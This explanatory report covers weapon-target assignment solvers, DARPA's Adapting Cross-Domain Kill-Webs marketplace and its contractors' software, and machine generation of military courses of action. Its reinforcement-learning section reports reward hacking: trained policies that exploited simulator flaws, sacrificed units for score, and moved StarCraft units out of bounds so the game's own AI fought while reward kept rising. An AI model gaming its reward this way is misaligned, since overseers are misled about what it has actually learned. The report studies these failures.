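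With many weapons, the difficulty is calculating a tight bound quickly. One of Ahuja and colleagues' bounds treats weapons as a flow through a network. Each target has a first slot, a second slot and so on, and each link from a weapon to a slot has a fixed gain. The gain in the first slot is exact. The gain in the second slot depends on which weapon came first, so the model assumes it was the least effective one, which leaves the most value to destroy. If B is second at target 1, the model gives it a gain of 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points, although the true gain after A is 0.8. The model never understates the damage, so its result is a safe upper bound.

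A second bound uses integer programming, which keeps the weapons whole and approximates the curve with straight segments. It is slower to calculate but usually tighter. Ahuja and colleagues also built a fast approximate method, which makes a first plan from the flow model and then improves it by exchanging weapons among up to eight targets. Exchanges correct the mistake in the example, since swapping A and B reduces the surviving value from 7.4 to 3.6. They tested all three on a desktop PC of the time:

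| Weapons | Targets | Exact, integer-programming bound | Exact, network-flow bound | Approximate, with exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.6 s | 4.4 s | under 0.001 s |
| 40 | 40 | 51 s | 2.9 hours | 0.02 s |
| 80 | 40 | 12 hours | no result | 0.11 s |
| 80 | 80 | 16 hours | no result | 0.16 s |
| 80 | 160 | 1 hour | 0.06 s | 0.22 s |

The ratio of weapons to targets affects the difficulty of the calculation as much as the size of the problem does. With 80 weapons and 160 targets, the flow method found the optimum in a fraction of a second. Few targets need a second weapon in that case, so the model rarely uses its inflated gains. The calculation is harder when a defender has more interceptors than there are attackers.

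The approximate method solved a case with 200 weapons and 400 targets in 2.5 seconds, and in every test its plan was within 0.01 per cent of the optimum. The static problem was therefore already manageable for most purposes in 2003. Exact methods can now handle large cases too. Andersen, Pavlikov and Toffolo (2022) used them on cases with up to 1,500 weapons and 1,000 targets, and within two hours found plans at most 2 per cent from the optimum.

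Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, solved problems with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. They also found exact answers in seconds to problems that had previously taken hours. Their software picks a complete set of weapons for each target instead of deciding on one shot at a time. It can calculate the target's chance of surviving each set beforehand, so the troublesome product becomes a fixed number. There are too many sets to list, so the software starts with a few and generates others only when they could improve the plan.

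### Auctions between units that can't share everything

These solvers need all the data in one place, which jamming may prevent. DARPA's DBM programme faced this problem, and the agency's ACK decision aid handles it by having units answer requests with offers. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach from operations research, an auction in which each unit knows only its own weapons and the identities and values of the targets. Each unit bids how much a shot would reduce the targets' surviving value, minus the cost of the weapon.

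Suppose A and B are on separate aircraft and weapons cost nothing. The auction runs as follows:

1. A bids 9 for target 1 and 6.4 for target 2. B bids 8 and 1.6.
2. The aircraft exchange bids, and each sorts the same combined list. Both accept the highest bid, A on target 1.
3. They delete A's other bid, because A has only one missile. They also delete B's bid on target 1, because its 8 points assumed that nobody else was firing there.
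4. B's bid on target 2 remains, so they accept it.

Mammadov and colleagues prove that the total gain is the sum of the gains from the accepted bids, here 9 + 1.6 = 10.6. Units can therefore accept many bids at once without checking how they interact, so they send fewer radio messages that an enemy could locate.

In the next round, neither aircraft can improve the plan by moving its own weapon. If A switches to target 2, 11.28 points survive, and if B switches to target 1, 8.2 survive. The auction stops at 7.4 because A and B would have to swap targets to reach 3.6, and each bid moves only one weapon. The method guarantees only a local optimum, but in simulations it still produced better plans with less communication than two older distributed methods.

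In the design by Mammadov and colleagues, units relay bids from neighbour to neighbour, so not every pair needs a direct link. But each unit waits until it has received bids from all the others before it accepts any, so a single aircraft cut off by jamming could hold up everyone. The design also assumes that units don't know how many others are taking part, which makes it unclear how they would know that the last bid had arrived. A time limit would end the wait, but two units might then work from different lists and each send a missile to the same target.

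### Solvers that learn

A learned solver does most of its calculation before the fight. Its developers train a neural network on many simulated battles, and in combat the network proposes an assignment almost at once. As early as 1989, *A Neural Network-Based Optimization Algorithm for the Static Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* applied a neural network to ballistic missile defence. Recent work uses the methods behind modern AI. *A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) reports that its model outperformed selected exact and approximate algorithms. An exact method finds the best possible plan if it runs to completion, so a learned solver can outperform it only by being faster or when a time limit stops the exact method early.

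Machine learning is more useful when the problem doesn't fit a simple formula. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) trained software by trial and error to decide which drones in a simulated swarm to intercept first. Compared with a hand-written rule, the software reduced average damage to the defended zones by 22 per cent and used 63 per cent of the available interceptor capacity, up from 55 per cent. The gain is useful, but because the comparison was with a simple rule, it doesn't show how much further a good optimiser could have reduced the damage.

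*Feasibility Ceilings Before Learning* reports a negative result for a single network that had to learn the whole interception task, including an assignment step that the Hungarian method solves exactly. The paper cautions that this result may not hold for networks designed to treat interchangeable drones alike. For plain static assignment, the results of Bertsimas and Paskov leave little reason to prefer a learned solver. It is sensible to use a network to estimate what is hard to calculate, such as how a swarm will move, and give those estimates to an exact solver.

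### Shots spread over time

Defenders often have time to fire, look at the result and fire again if needed. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) gives formulas for this and for firing missiles together. Two missiles that each hit with probability 0.7 destroy a target with probability 0.91 either way, but firing in sequence uses an average of 1.3 missiles instead of 2 because the second is needed only 30 per cent of the time. Firing in sequence requires enough time for a second shot and a sensor that can detect whether the first one worked.

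Planning several rounds is much harder than planning one. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who can fire a fixed number of shots per round and learns the results at the end of each. The best next salvo depends on which threats are still alive, and n threats have 2ⁿ possible sets of survivors, or about a million for 20 threats. With 20 shots per round, the defender also has 69 billion ways to divide them among 20 live threats.

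Simple rules can fail even in small cases. In one example, the defender has three rounds of three shots against three threats, and a single shot fails against them with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 respectively. The best first salvo sends two shots at the hardest threat, one at the second and none at the easiest, which a later shot will probably destroy. Firing one shot at each threat does worse. Concentrating on the hardest threat can also fail. With two rounds of three shots against four threats, and failure probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the best first salvo sends no shots at the hardest one.

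The right plan also depends on what the defender wants. Chen and colleagues compare three aims: destroying every threat as soon as possible, maximising the chance of destroying them all by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible on threats already destroyed. The classic WTA problem has a fourth aim, which is to reduce the total value of the threats that survive. Suppose a ship has two interceptors, and time to fire only once, against two missiles of equal value. Each interceptor has a 0.5 probability of stopping the first missile if fired at it, and 0.1 for the second. Firing both at the first stops an average of 0.75 missiles, but the second always gets through. Firing one at each stops an average of only 0.6 but gives a 5 per cent chance of stopping both. If a single hit would sink the ship, the second plan is better, but a solver cannot determine that from the probabilities alone.

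Chen and colleagues found that spreading fire evenly over the surviving threats works well. It is optimal for all three aims if the threats are equally hard to destroy or if there are at most two shots per round. If the number of shots keeps pace with the number of threats and no threat is extremely easy or hard to destroy, clearing them all takes, on average, at most a fixed number of rounds more than the optimal policy, however many threats there are. But they point out that even one extra round matters to a ship under attack.

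The model only allocates shots. Planners need the methods for generating courses of action if they must also move forces, refuel aircraft or suppress radars first.

### Assigning the sensor and the link as well

In a kill web, a weapon also needs a sensor to guide it and a link to carry the data, so the model can replace each weapon with a combination of sensor, link and weapon. The probability pᵢⱼ then covers the whole combination, and new conditions limit how many engagements each sensor and link can support. This makes the problem much larger. Against 20 targets, the imaginary force with 20 sensors, 5 command nodes and 30 weapons has 30 × 20 = 600 weapon-target pairs, but 3,000 × 20 = 60,000 possible chains.

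Choosing the weapons first and the sensors afterwards can give a worse plan. Suppose A and B both need the same radar, which can guide only one missile at a time. Software that assigns weapons first puts A on target 2 and B on target 1, because that plan would leave 3.6. But the radar can support only one of these shots. The better one is B's, which leaves 2 + 8 = 10. Software that took the radar into account from the start would have fired A at target 1 and left 1 + 8 = 9.

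Hindsberger and Vidal (2000) studied how to assign scarce air-defence radars to the targets they would illuminate for missiles. They used an approximate search because the problem was too complex for an exact one. Their method was for research only, and the Danish air force adopted a very different one. More recently, Wang, Wang and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a graph neural network to assign sensors and weapons together as a battle changes (*融合深度强化学习与图神经网络的动态武器目标分配优化*). Mammadov and colleagues describe another method that assigns both, but it needs instant knowledge of every sensor and weapon, which a force under jamming is unlikely to have.

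Links also have limits. *Zero-Shot Generalization in Combinatorial IoBT Optimization using Hybrid GNN-DRL* (Gkelias, Leung and colleagues, 2026) studied a battlefield network in which video from drones competes for bandwidth and computing power. A learned solver chose which tasks to accept, where to process them and how to route the data. It came within about 5.5 per cent of an exact solver's result and handled 1,500 tasks in under a minute. The comparison with an exact solver makes this stronger evidence than the drone-swarm study. But the tasks were simulated data-processing jobs, and a minute is too long to wait between updates to a missile in flight.

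### When the inputs are wrong

An exact solver finds the best plan for the numbers it is given. Ahuja and colleagues generated their test data at random, with kill probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, because the real figures are classified. Random data are fine for measuring a solver's speed, but a real plan depends on real probabilities. These are hard to estimate because they change with weather, jamming and the enemy's latest countermeasures, and militaries can afford few live tests. If B hit a target like target 1 in 8 of 10 tests, its true probability could plausibly be between 0.44 and 0.97.

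Errors in the estimated probabilities often change a plan's expected result without changing which plan is best. In the example, sending A to target 2 and B to target 1 remains the best choice as long as B's probability against target 1 is above 0.42. But if that probability is 0.5, the plan leaves 6.6 points instead of the forecast 3.6, and the commander may have kept too little in reserve. If planners have no good estimates, Chen and colleagues recommend spreading fire evenly, since that requires knowing only which threats remain.

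Target values are harder to check than probabilities because no test can measure them. Someone has to decide how much more an airfield matters than a radar, or a missile heading for a port than one heading for a barracks. If the commander rated target 2 at 2 points instead of 8, the best plan would be to fire both weapons at target 1. Mammadov and colleagues take the values as given, as in the classic model. The software therefore applies priorities that a person set, perhaps months earlier for a different situation, even when its choice of targets appears objective.

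The basic formula also has no penalty for using missiles, so it never favours saving one that has any chance of a hit. After A has fired at target 1, a second shot from B removes only another 0.8 points, and a crew with few missiles might prefer to keep that missile. Mammadov and colleagues add a penalty for each weapon, which a person must set. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) instead treats surviving targets and weapons spent as two separate aims, so that someone can compare the trade-offs before choosing. Legal prohibitions need to be rules that remove forbidden pairings from the list, because if planners enter a protected site only as a high penalty, a valuable enough target beside it can outweigh that penalty.

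Deception can put false targets on the list. If target 1 has only a 30 per cent chance of being real, its expected value is 10 × 0.3 = 3, and B's shot at it removes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 points on average. If a missile is valued at 2 points, the software still fires, and 70 per cent of the time it wastes the missile on a decoy. That may be the right decision once, but an enemy who can make decoys more cheaply than the defender can make missiles will repeat the trick. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which uses a language model to reassign weapons during a fight, lists deception and unpredictable movement among the difficulties. A more capable solver doesn't remove them, because it still lacks information about whether the target is real.

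Small errors can also make a plan unstable. In the example, A should join B against target 1 if target 2's value is below 2.25, and engage target 2 if it is above. If a noisy sensor makes the estimated value alternate between 2.2 and 2.3 every second, the software will keep switching A between targets for a gain of only 0.04 points, and a launcher that needs ten seconds to turn might never fire.

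One remedy is to change an assignment only when the gain exceeds a set margin. With a margin of 0.5 points, A would stay on target 1 until target 2's value rose to about 2.9. This stops the switching but also delays the response to a real change. A slow launcher needs a larger margin than a weapon that can change targets in a second.

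## How Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs offers commanders a choice of assets

The assignment problem treats every weapon as available to whoever runs the solver. But in a joint force, the best missile for an Army commander's target may be on a Navy destroyer whose captain wants to keep it to defend the ship. DARPA started Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK) to help commanders find and request such assets during a fight. According to HigherGov's *Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-webs (ACK)* (2018), the agency published its call for proposals on 20 July 2018 and closed it in late September.

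### Why no single planner can do the job

*ACK*, DARPA's web page for the programme, describes three obstacles. During a fight, commanders know little about which assets are available in other domains (air, land, sea, space and cyberspace). Each domain also has its own missions and authorities, which makes it hard to weigh the value of helping another domain against the harm to its own work. When commanders have several very different options, they also need a quick way to compare them.

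A central optimiser would have to overcome the first two obstacles before it could start calculating. It would need current data on every asset, including secret ones, and the authority to take a missile from one commander and give it to another. It would also need information that databases often lack, such as the fact that a crew has been awake for 20 hours. DARPA wrote in its March 2019 budget request that, even within air operations, planners handled reconnaissance, strikes and the use of radio frequencies largely separately.

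Tim Grayson of DARPA said that ACK would identify a "good enough" capability for troops at the tactical level (C4ISRNET, 2020), a more modest aim than finding the best possible assignment. Much of the expected gain came from using spare capacity. If 30 drones are each busy 60 per cent of the time, an average of 12 are free at any moment, but a commander in another service cannot easily tell which. Lisa Sanders, the science and technology director at Special Operations Command, hoped that ACK would let operators make decisions "that their brain wouldn't have come up with on its own".

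### From a request to a list of options

DARPA adapted methods from e-commerce and online auctions. In outline, the exchange works like this:

1. A user asks for an effect, such as destroying a radar within 20 minutes.
2. Software acting for the owners of sensors, weapons and support aircraft returns offers.
3. The tool combines the offers into complete options and recommends one.
4. The user selects an option, and the tool passes on the tasks.

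DARPA called the pool of assets a "Capability Marketplace". Users would reach it through a "Virtual Liaison", which DARPA describes as a "service abstraction", a software term for a simple interface that hides the workings behind it. The name recalls the liaison officers whom military services post to each other's headquarters to explain what their own side can do. Grayson says an available asset "raises its hand". Assets could offer communications as well as weapons, for instance by reporting how much spare bandwidth they had.

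The tool has to combine each weapon with the support it needs before ranking the options, because that support can change which weapon is best. Suppose an Army commander values destroying a radar at 10 points, and each owner rates the burden of lending an asset on the same scale. The commander could use a fighter, which needs a tanker, or a missile or rocket, either of which needs a drone to track the radar.

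| Option | Chance of success | Cost of weapon | Cost of support | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force fighter and tanker | 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Navy missile and drone | 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| Army rocket and drone | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

If the tool leaves out the supporting tanker and drone, the fighter looks best, with a gain of 8 − 3 = 5 against 4 for the missile. Once it includes them, the missile is the better choice.

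Two users may want the same drone. If the software reserves it while the first user decides, the second can't have it, even if the first ends up picking something else. Without a reservation, one user may select a drone that is no longer available. DARPA's page does not specify whether ACK reserved assets.

Suppliers could offer an effect without revealing how they would achieve it, so the owner of a secret jammer could offer to silence a radar without disclosing that the jammer exists. But hiding the method also makes it harder to tell whether two offers are independent. Suppose a commander accepts two offers, each with a 0.7 chance of success, and assumes they are independent, which gives a 0.91 chance that at least one succeeds. Unknown to the commander, both depend on one satellite, which has a 0.875 chance of surviving jamming. If the satellite survives, each offer has a 0.8 chance of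 success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is actually 0.875 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.84. The tool could correct for this only if the suppliers entered the satellite in its data, though the tool could still hide that information from the user.

DARPA deliberately left route planning out of ACK. "How you get there, how you're going to do it, don't care," Grayson said. A separate program, ASTARTE, was to find safe paths through airspace shared with other aircraft and shells. The split keeps each program simpler, but a ranking of assets that leaves out the route can be wrong. For example, a rocket that could hit in 4 minutes looks faster than a fighter that needs 12, but if helicopters must first be cleared from the rocket's path, and that takes 10 minutes, the rocket needs 14 minutes and the fighter is faster.

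Work on ASTARTE has continued. ASDNews' *Raytheon Demos Critical Software System to Improve Decision* (2025) describes a trial with real and simulated forces, in which Army and Air Force staff used the software to resolve airspace conflicts while attacking targets with aircraft, helicopters and ground fire. Each operator saw only the information relevant to their job. The software's recommendations reportedly saved time and improved decisions compared with current methods.

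### Costs, priorities and refusals

The points in the example are illustrative, because DARPA's page gives no formula for costs or priorities. According to the page, the programme was still "investigating the right bid and offer language" for buyers and suppliers. This language is the hardest part of the design because it has to express what a destroyer's captain gives up by lending a missile.

Costs from different owners are comparable only if they use the same scale. Suppose the Air Force scores a loan by how much it delays the day's missions and the Navy scores it by how few missiles would be left. The fighter's 3 and the missile's 5 then measure different things, so subtracting both from the Army's 10 is meaningless. A joint commander could set a common scale by ranking the missions of all the services, but this would restore part of the central planning that the marketplace was meant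 to avoid.

The simplest way for an owner to refuse is to make no offer, but then the user can't tell whether the owner refused, had nothing in range or had a broken radio. An explicit refusal would be more useful, because the user could appeal to a commander senior to both. An owner who would release the missile to save a carrier but not to destroy a truck could instead offer it at a very high price.

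The commander who needs help makes the final selection, but it is unclear from DARPA's descriptions whether a person approves the offer on the other side. If an officer has to approve each offer, the exchange may take as long as a telephone call. If software makes offers from preset rules, the owner has delegated the decision to lend the asset, perhaps hours before anyone asks for it. Who approves the offer matters because, in Grayson's account, it sounded binding: "You said you can do it, go execute that mission."

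### BAE's software for changing a plan

Assets that could take on a new task are usually already assigned to another. BAE Systems therefore approached ACK as a problem of changing an existing plan. It built the Multi-domain Adaptive Request Service (MARS) with Carnegie Mellon University and Uncharted Software. Munoz reports in *DARPA awards BAE Systems development deal for AI-enhanced battle management tools* that the first phase was to last 12 months and cost $3.1 million. MARS was to identify the sensors and support available in every domain and visually show the user the advantages and disadvantages of each. According to Seapower, it would replace manual methods of checking which assets were available and coordinating their use.

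MARS reads information feeds to track the progress of each planned task. When a new target appears, it generates options for fitting an attack on it into the plan. For example, two fighters might be due to bomb a bridge at 10:40, protected by a jamming aircraft that has to leave at 10:50. A mobile missile launcher then appears near their route. Attacking it would delay their arrival at the bridge until 10:55, five minutes after the jammer had left. The software could propose refuelling the jammer so that it can stay, or sending another pair of fighters to the bridge. Either change may disrupt other missions, so such software needs data on the whole plan and its current state.

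BAE demonstrated MARS at the end of the first phase by updating a plan in real time during a live exercise. The software could add tasks against new targets to a plan with hundreds of missions in "fractions of a second per target", according to Seapower's *DARPA Selects BAE Systems to Advance Autonomy Software for Multi-Domain Mission Planning*. At 0.1 to 0.9 seconds each, 100 new targets would take 10 to 90 seconds, which is fast enough for most air operations. That covers only the calculation. Asset owners also need time to agree, and crews need time to change course.

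Adapting a plan quickly is also easier than adapting it well. A program that inserts targets one at a time can assign the first target the only aircraft that could have dealt with the second. BAE's announcement does not compare the adapted plans with plans made from scratch, or report whether any crew flew a mission that MARS had changed.

In 2021 DARPA gave BAE Systems $6.5 million for a second phase, to handle larger problems and assess costs and benefits quickly. BAE described the software as "semi-autonomous". The award was a step towards the programme's ultimate goal of a full-scale demonstration in realistic conditions.

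### Raytheon's software in exercises

Raytheon BBN, a Raytheon research subsidiary, had the larger contract. Its program was called ARAKNID, short for Anytime Reasoning and Analysis for Kill-Web Negotiation and Instantiation across Domains. In computer science, an "anytime" method finds a usable answer quickly and improves it for as long as it runs, which suits a commander who may have ten seconds or ten minutes to decide.

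In the first phase, ARAKNID explored multiple options and recommended courses of action. According to *Raytheon Technologies, DARPA to Enter Cross-Domain Software Project's Second Phase* (Hoffman, 2020), the second phase was to add harder scenarios, more kinds of assets and explanations of the recommendations. Without explanations, a commander who sees only a score in the marketplace can't tell whether a destroyer's missile came second because it is less likely to hit or because the Navy wants to keep it.

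ARAKNID was probably the ACK software in the September 2020 ABMS demonstration, since ExecutiveBiz's *Raytheon Technologies Demos ARAKNID Battle Mgmt Tech for DARPA; Brad Tousley Quoted* reports that it was tested with the Air Force's command-and-control platform in an "on-ramp", the service's name for ABMS demonstrations. DARPA's security staff approved the ACK software within days, and DARPA then hosted it on a secure network for the September demonstration.

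In 2021 Raytheon took ARAKNID to Global Information Dominance Experiment 3, a multinational exercise led by US Northern Command. The software generated and scored courses of action, and in one scenario commanders chose its proposal to scramble fighters against an airborne target. Leishman reports in *Raytheon Demos Battlefield decision Support Tech at Northcom-led Multinational Exercise* that this plan shortened the time to intercept, but gives no times. The choice shows that commanders found at least one proposal acceptable. It is weaker evidence that the software found something new, because air-defence staff would normally send fighters to meet an unknown aircraft.

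DARPA said it was assessing how much computing power and bandwidth the marketplace needed, how many buyers and suppliers it could handle, and how far ahead it could plan, but it never published the results. Neither DARPA nor the two companies released figures for how often owners refused requests, how often commanders rejected the top recommendation, or how the software's choices compared with those of an experienced staff. They also did not report the time from a request to a firm commitment, which matters most to someone under attack.

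### How a market compares with a central planner

A market saves little calculation time, because solvers like Bertsimas and Paskov's take only seconds. A central planner loses far more time collecting data and obtaining permission, and a market saves that time only if the owners' software can answer by itself. If officers have to answer and three services each take four minutes, the user waits four minutes when the services work in parallel and twelve when they work in sequence.

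The market does need less information in one place. If 50 assets each report their condition to a central planner once a second, they send 50 × 600 = 30,000 messages in ten minutes. In a market, a request to all 50 owners and their replies take 100 messages, so ten requests take 1,000. At 300 requests in ten minutes, or one every two seconds, the market would need as many messages as the central planner, and a large battle could produce more requests than that. A market could reduce the traffic by sending each request only to owners likely to be useful, but then it might miss the unexpected offer that Sanders hoped for.

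A market assigns assets without a view of the whole battle. Suppose a request worth 4 points takes the only jammer, and a minute later someone else needs it for a task worth 10. A central planner that expected the second request could hold the jammer back. In a market, the jammer's owner would have to expect that request and ask for more than 4 points. To address this, ACK let commanders reassign assets as well as assign them, which works as long as the jammer hasn't already flown too far from the second task.

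When links fail, the market degrades more gradually than a central planner does. If a supplier loses contact, the user loses only that supplier's offers, whereas losing a central planner stops all planning until a backup takes over. The user can also set a deadline and choose from the offers that have arrived, instead of waiting for every bid as units do in the auction by Mammadov and colleagues. But a user cut off from the marketplace gets no offers and would need an earlier plan or their own weapons.

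The units in that auction also have the same priorities, so none of them gains by misstating a bid, but ACK's suppliers have missions of their own. If the Navy raises the stated cost of its missile from 5 to 7 points to keep it, the missile's expected gain falls from 3 to 1, and the fighter wins with 2. The joint force is 1 point worse off, and nobody outside the Navy can easily show that the stated cost was false. Users can exaggerate too, by rating every target as vital.

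In a commercial auction, buyers who exaggerate their needs pay for it with their own money. A military version could give each commander a budget of points, but a unit that used its points in the morning might have none left if it came under attack in the afternoon. Checking the records after each battle would discourage the worst abuses without leaving any unit short of points. Central planning doesn't prevent misreporting either, since an owner who wants to keep an aircraft can falsely report that it needs repairs.

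These differences favour a market for requests that cross services, where owners know things they can't or won't share. A central solver is better within a single ship or air-defence battery, because one commander already has the data and the authority.

### The end of ACK and the larger programme beside it

Raytheon's part of ACK ended on 29 September 2023. HigherGov's *FA875019C0056*, a contract record, shows that the company won its contract in March 2019 in a competition with 13 bids, and that the contract's value grew from $11.1 million to $18.6 million. DARPA's page names no service that took over the software, and still describes ACK in the future tense. It is therefore unclear from the public record whether the marketplace failed, ended as a successful experiment, or continued inside another programme.

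The closest candidate for a successor to ACK is Joint All-Domain Warfighting Software (JAWS), although it began while ACK was still running. Shephard Media's *DARPA chases comprehensive battlespace awareness with JAWS* reports that DARPA hired Systems and Technology Research (STR), a software company, in December 2020 and Raytheon a month later. JAWS uses automation and predictive analytics to coordinate kill webs across a theatre of war. Shephard Media's *Raytheon continues JAWS work for DARPA to coordinate kill webs* reports that JAWS was meant to feed into what is now CJADC2.

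JAWS seems to have leaned more towards central planning than ACK did. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Raytheon moves forward with battle management software job to enable military planning* (2022) describes tools for distributed command and control that use links between machines to centralise planning. The same publication's *STR moves to advanced development in DARPA project* (2023) identifies JAWS's users as joint force commanders, who work across the services. They have more authority to settle competing claims than an Army officer asking the Navy for a missile, so they need a market less.

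DARPA also spent more on JAWS than on ACK. In January 2025 it ordered a fourth phase of JAWS from STR for $9.7 million, Military & Aerospace Electronics (2025) reported. The announced JAWS awards to STR and Raytheon add up to about $97 million, compared with about $28 million for BAE's and Raytheon's work on ACK. Planning for a whole theatre is a bigger job, so the difference doesn't show that DARPA thought central planning worked better.

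The agency has since extended its interest to inventing tactics. In April 2026 it invited companies to a meeting about DISCORD, a programme to develop an "AI-native tactics engine", according to SamSearch's *Disruption Through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD) Proposers Day* (2026).

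## How machines generate courses of action

ACK matched assets to requests and left routes to other software. A course of action also has to specify where each unit goes and in what order, so there are many more possibilities. If ten units can each do one of five things, a single round has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, which methods for assigning weapons to targets can handle. Six rounds have 5⁶⁰, or nearly 10⁴². No computer can list them all, so planning software has to find good plans while examining only a tiny fraction of them.

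To do this it needs four things:

- **State:** where the units are, what fuel and weapons they have left, and what the commander knows about the enemy.
- **Actions:** what each unit may do next, such as move, fire, refuel or wait.
- **Model:** a way to work out what the actions lead to, usually a simulator.
- **Score:** a number for how good the result is.

Four families of methods use these ingredients in different ways. They are search, reinforcement learning, game theory and language models.

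### Searching for plans that obey the rules

A constraint solver looks for plans that satisfy fixed rules about fuel, timing and range. For example, suppose a fighter has to bomb a radar between 10:00 and 10:15, while a jammer is covering it. The radar is 50 minutes from base and the fighter has fuel for 90 minutes, so it needs a tanker for the round trip. The tanker waits on the route, 20 minutes from base, but isn't free until 9:40, and refuelling takes 10 minutes.

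If the fighter refuels on the way out, it leaves the tanker at 9:50 at the earliest and reaches the radar at 10:20, which is too late. If it refuels on the way home, it can take off at 9:10, bomb the radar at 10:00 and meet the tanker at 10:30, after 80 minutes in the air. The solver rejects the first plan and keeps the second without simulating any fighting. But the second plan leaves only 10 minutes of fuel. If the pilot spends 11 minutes evading a missile, the fighter won't reach the tanker. The solver will allow for such a delay only if someone has written a rule requiring a fuel reserve.

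Rules like these usually leave too many plans to try. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, describe a program from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that decides where to place a battalion's platoons. It takes a map of Rådmansö, near the town of Norrtälje, with 14 places where fighting could occur, and the routes of 16 enemy platoons. Ten defending platoons can deploy in 14¹⁰ ways, or about 289 billion. The program searches them as follows:

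1. It starts with 256 deployments chosen to cover the range of possibilities, then simulates and scores each one.
2. It makes new deployments from the better ones, either by moving one platoon, usually to somewhere nearby, or by a genetic algorithm, which mostly mixes two deployments together.
3. It simulates each new deployment, adds it to the list and drops the worst.
4. It stops when 17 rounds in a row have produced nothing good enough for the top 40.

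With ten platoons, this meant trying about 4,500 deployments, which took an average of 456 seconds on twelve processor cores. The program also found that seven platoons could stop the enemy's sixteen. Its best seven-platoon plan placed one platoon forward to delay the enemy and five together farther back for the main battle.

A plan's score is 1.1 times the enemy's remaining strength minus 0.2 times the defenders', and lower is better. A strength of 1 is a full armoured battalion. A plan that destroys the whole enemy force and leaves the defenders with 0.3 scores −0.06. One that leaves the enemy with 0.1 and the defenders with 0.5 scores 0.11 − 0.10 = 0.01. The program ranks the first plan higher, but a commander who expects a second attack might prefer the second plan.

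Schubert and colleagues worried that a commander who sees only the top plan can do little except accept or reject it. The next best plans are often nearly identical, so the program groups similar ones and shows the best of each group. With seven platoons, it found 51 groups, only two of which contained a winning plan.

The program's main weakness is that its simulated enemy follows the same routes whatever the defenders do. A deployment that wins in the simulation may do so only because the enemy does not try to avoid it. The simulation also ignores terrain and weather.

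Monte Carlo tree search builds a plan one move at a time. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Based Tactical Maneuvering* (2020) explains that the method only needs to run a simulator, not see its inner workings. The software stores the moves it has tried as a branching tree. Starting from the top, it repeatedly follows promising moves to a position with untried moves, adds one of them, plays random moves from there to the end, and records the result for every move along the path.

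It has to divide its time between moves that have done well and moves it has barely tried. A common rule is to pick the move with the highest value of

average result + c × √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of tries so far, n is the number for this move, and c sets how much the software explores. Suppose c is 1, and the software has tried a left hook 10 times with an average result of 0.6 and a right hook twice with an average of 0.5. The left hook gets 0.6 + √(2.48/10) = 1.10 and the right hook gets 0.5 + √(2.48/2) = 1.61. The software tries the right hook next, because two tries say little about it.

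*Combat Models for RTS Games* (2016) used tree search to direct armies in the strategy game StarCraft against the game's built-in opponent. The search lost no games when it used the two best models of combat, but a hand-written script lost only 2 per cent of its games and won the rest. The test conditions also helped the search, which had access to the whole map and ran while the game was paused.

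A real battle doesn't pause, and its search tree is much bigger. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) concludes that conventional search becomes less viable in combat simulations because they have so many units, actions and turns. Planners can shrink the tree by allowing fewer moves. In *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (2026), which studies one spacecraft chasing another, the search picks one of nine engine settings and holds it for three time steps. Even so, ten successive choices produce 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible paths. Limiting the moves can also exclude good manoeuvres.

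### Learning from simulated battles

In reinforcement learning, software fights many simulated battles and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The output is a policy, a rule that picks an action for whatever state arises, so it can respond when a battle departs from the original plan. Training tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value.

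Researchers sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory trained such a policy in OpSim, a military simulator. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) reports that the training took 212,000 simulated battles and 44 hours. The policy and a commander that followed rules written by military experts fought the same scenario. The policy lost an average of 0.4 units, compared with about 4 for the rule-based commander, and enemy losses were 8.4 rather than 5.4. It did this by fighting only with its most lethal companies, which had Abrams tanks and Bradley infantry fighting vehicles, and keeping its more vulnerable units away from the enemy.

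That is a sensible tactic, and nobody had programmed it. But in earlier experiments the same project's software had exploited the fact that armoured vehicles could cross terrain that was supposed to be impassable. The researchers warn that such tricks often go unnoticed during training, until someone studies what the policy does. They also found that policies would sacrifice units for a higher final score. Penalising losses helps, but the penalty is hard to balance against the other goals.

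Software trained this way often exploits mistakes in its simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 cases of AI finding unexpected solutions. In one, software trained to control small groups of StarCraft II units learned to run them out of the area where it had control, at which point the game's own, fairly competent AI took over and fought for it. Its reward kept rising, so it appeared to be learning to fight. The researchers had to change how the boundary worked.

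A policy can also exploit the score while obeying every rule of the simulator. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes a US Army Cyber Institute prototype meant to give the leaders of small units a plan within six hours. A squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad in a simulated village. The researchers used a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000 and ran the simulation at 50 times normal speed. The main rewards were:

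| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (ends the battle) | +5 |
| Own squad destroyed (ends the battle) | −5 |
| Each enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| Each friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
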